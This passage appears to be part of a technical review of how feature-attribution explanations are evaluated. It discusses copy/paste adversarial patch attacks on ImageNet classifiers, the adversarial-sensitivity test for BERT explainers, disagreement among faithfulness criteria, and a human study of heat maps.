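Here $A$ pastes the generated patch into picture $x$ at position $l$ after a distortion $t$, such as a rotation. $J$ is the loss for the target class $y$, and $R$ is a penalty on fine-grained patterns. A patch that works on only one photograph of a bee would have a high average loss. This matters because such a patch could exploit a quirk of that photograph, and the aim is to learn what the model associates with flies when shown a bee.

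The traffic light is good evidence that the coloured circles mattered. The generated patches might have worked through some pattern that people can't see, but a photograph of a real traffic light would be unlikely to contain the same pattern. The researchers also tried a more standard tool, which creates pictures that strongly activate the output for "fly", but found little in those pictures to suggest a traffic light.

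### What a successful copy/paste attack leaves unclear

An attack's success depends partly on the person interpreting the patches. One person saw coloured circles and thought of a traffic light, but another might have tried balloons. The 2021 paper doesn't compare people who saw the patches with people who knew only the names of the two classes.

The examples are also selected. For three of the four attacks, Casper and colleagues allowed themselves ten natural photographs to paste. They show the six pictures, out of 50, in which the target class gained most. If an arbitrary object had a 5 per cent chance of working, ten attempts would produce at least one success 40 per cent of the time. They describe their evaluation as a proof of concept.

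Later experiments, in an appendix to the 2023 paper, show how much the criterion for success matters. They used SNAFUE, one of the paper's two new tools, to automate copy/paste attacks. SNAFUE makes ten adversarial patches, searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 that the network represents most similarly to those patches, and keeps the ten that work best. It excludes images that the network would place anywhere near the target class. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet models that Casper and colleagues knew of, so finding such attacks doesn't require human ingenuity.

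They then ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of similar classes. Of the 50,000 natural patches it chose, 6.9 per cent worked on at least half of the source pictures. In all but one of the pairs, at least one patch worked on at least one picture, but each pair had 500 combinations of patch and picture, so a single success was almost guaranteed. When the classes were unrelated (clothing and traffic objects), 54 per cent of the 1,000 patches worked at least once, but only one worked on half of the pictures.

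The appendix also includes a control that pasted in pieces of photographs of the target class. Of these pieces, 10.4 per cent worked on at least half of the source pictures, a higher share than for SNAFUE's patches. This is unsurprising, since a picture of a fly is an obvious way to suggest "fly", but it shows that the success rate alone is a poor measure of insight. The traffic light is interesting because few people would have predicted it without the explanation.

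A stronger test would divide people at random into groups that see explanations from different tools, explanations made for other classes, or none at all. Each person would write down a fixed number of objects to paste before anyone tried them, and the researchers would test every object on new pictures and report every result. The difference between the groups would measure what the explanations added. The test could include attribution methods, but they would be at a disadvantage because a heat map shows where to look, and the person would still have to work out what to paste.

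### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose a test for text classifiers that uses attacks the explainer doesn't guide. They attack a text until its label changes, explain the original and the altered text, and measure how much the explanation changes. They argue that a different answer must come from different reasoning, so a faithful explanation should change too. They treat this as a necessary condition for faithfulness but don't claim it is sufficient.

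The distance between two explanations is

$$d = \frac{1 - \tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle texts with different words. Identical rankings have a distance of 0, unrelated rankings about 0.5 and reversed rankings 1. Manna and Sett averaged this over successful attacks of three kinds: replacing words with synonyms, misspelling words, and changing details such as names and places. They tested six explainers on three datasets with two models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT.

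They compared the results with comprehensiveness, sufficiency and agreement with leave-one-out scores, all of which remove words instead of attacking them. These are some of the results for BERT on SST-2, a set of film reviews:

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Adversarial sensitivity (synonyms) | Rank on removal tests | Rank on adversarial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
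| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 | 5 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 | 6 | 5 |

The ranks combine all the removal tests and all three attacks. The version labeled Integrated Gradients here probably omits the usual multiplication by the input, so the "× input" version is closer to the method described at the start.

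Manna and Sett conclude that the gradient and Integrated Gradients aren't sensitive enough, but the score may depend mostly on whether an explainer uses signed values. In a two-class linear model, a word's contribution to "negative" is its contribution to "positive" with the sign reversed. If an attack changes the predicted class by replacing one word out of ten, the signed scores of the other nine words reverse their order, while their absolute scores keep the same order. For the same model, a correct signed explanation must then have a distance of at least 0.8, while a correct explanation in absolute values has a distance of at most 0.2.

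The published figures fit this account. On the two-class datasets, LIME scored between 0.72 and 0.86 and the gradient between 0.04 and 0.20. AG News has more than two classes, so changing the label does not necessarily reverse every score, and LIME's distances fell on that dataset while the gradient's rose. Repeating the test with signed and absolute versions of every explainer would be an easy way to check the account.

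The test also needs a random control. An explainer that drew a new random ranking for every text would score about 0.5. That is well above the gradient's score in every experiment and close to the scores of Integrated Gradients, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.58. A high score therefore can't show that an explainer has found the right words.

The results for the attack that changes names and places may be based on very few texts. BERT's reported accuracy on SST-2 rises from 92.43 per cent before the attack to 99.42 per cent after it. The second figure is probably the share of correct predictions that stayed correct, in which case the attack flipped only about 0.6 per cent of them.

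### Why criteria for faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that when two tests rank explainers differently, asking which one is right is often a mistake, because the tests may be testing different claims. They rewrite eight existing criteria in a common form and find that the criteria do differ in this way. Some test whether the scores predict how the output changes, some test whether disturbing the marked features changes the output, and others test whether the marked features support the prediction on their own.

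The main conclusion is that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because it doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. Researchers could combine the criteria or look for the most accurate one if they were all imperfect measures of the same quantity. But if the criteria measure different things, researchers have to justify their choice of criterion by what the explanation is for.

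The paper gives an example from credit scoring, where lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. In one hypothetical application, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A version of SHAP divides the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each. A notice with two reasons therefore lists missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

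The same conflict would arise in a guided attack that replaced one feature with its value for an approved applicant. The attack would work best on credit history or credit use, which SHAP ranks below the other two features. SHAP would therefore score worse than an explainer that rated each feature by the effect of changing it alone, even though SHAP had divided the joint effect as intended. If either factor alone were enough to trigger the whole penalty, changing only one would have no effect, and the attack would identify neither.

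Shanklin and colleagues support their argument with formal examples rather than an experiment, so they don't show how often the criteria disagree on real models. Two criteria could disagree on a few inputs and still give similar average rankings. None of the eight criteria is a guided attack.

### Whether automatic scores predict help to people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heat maps help people judge a classifier's answers. Participants saw an image with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw an explanation. The study had 161 participants for ImageNet and 159 for Stanford Dogs, a harder set of 120 breeds. The images included correct predictions, ordinary mistakes and mistakes caused by PGD attacks.

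| What participants saw besides the image and label | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and a map of the most eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

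Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class a high score. On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heat map weren't statistically significant. On Stanford Dogs, people who saw Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people who saw only the model's confidence.

The map of the most eye-catching object comes from a separate network and contains no information about the classifier's reasoning, yet it did about as well as Grad-CAM. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people with any of the heat maps did better than the classifier alone. A map can apparently help people by drawing their attention to the object, whether or not the classifier relied on it, so its helpfulness is weak evidence that it is faithful to the classifier.

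Nguyen and colleagues also found that three automatic scores correlated poorly with people's accuracy. One, the pointing game, checks whether the map's highest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The other two measure how much the map overlaps with the box. All three measure how well the map matches the object, not the model's reasoning, and none involves an attack. The result suggests that an automatic score may not predict usefulness, but it doesn't show how well a guided attack would predict it.

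After a pilot for the study, the researchers dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their maps were too noisy to be useful to participants. The gradient has done very well in some attack tests, so a map can guide an attack well without being useful to people.

### How closely the rankings agree

None of the studies in this section correlates a ranking from guided attacks with the position of a known cause, another measure of faithfulness, or people's performance, so they don't quantify how well success on guided attacks predicts any of these.

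The closest available figure comes from the ranks in the table for BERT on SST-2, though adversarial sensitivity is not a guided attack. For $n$ explainers, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between explainer $i$'s two ranks. The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation between adversarial sensitivity and the removal tests is 0.66. With the leave-one-out test alone, it falls to 0.37. Manna and Sett compare the rankings but don't report a coefficient.

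Six explainers are too few to draw firm conclusions from either figure. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.66 in either direction would occur about 18 per cent of the time. The correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 14 explainers, about 0.54 would be enough, provided they were not minor variants of each other. The experimenter should also leave random maps and edge detectors out of the correlation, because they can inflate the agreement, as they may have done in the shared-perturbation test of Nieradzik and colleagues.

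Before comparing the two tests, the experimenter should measure how consistently each one ranks explainers, using the same model and images for both. If a guided attack ranks explainers differently on two halves of the same image set, its rankings can't correlate strongly with any other measure. In the shared-perturbation test, the rankings from different combinations of dataset and network agreed only moderately.

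Two reliable tests might correlate weakly because one measures sensitivity and the other contribution, as the results for the gradient suggest, so a low correlation would not show that either was faulty. The experimenter could check this by repeating the guided attack with budgets proportional to each feature's distance from the baseline, which favours contribution. If the ranking then moved closer to the one from planted triggers, the original disagreement probably arose because the tests measured different things.
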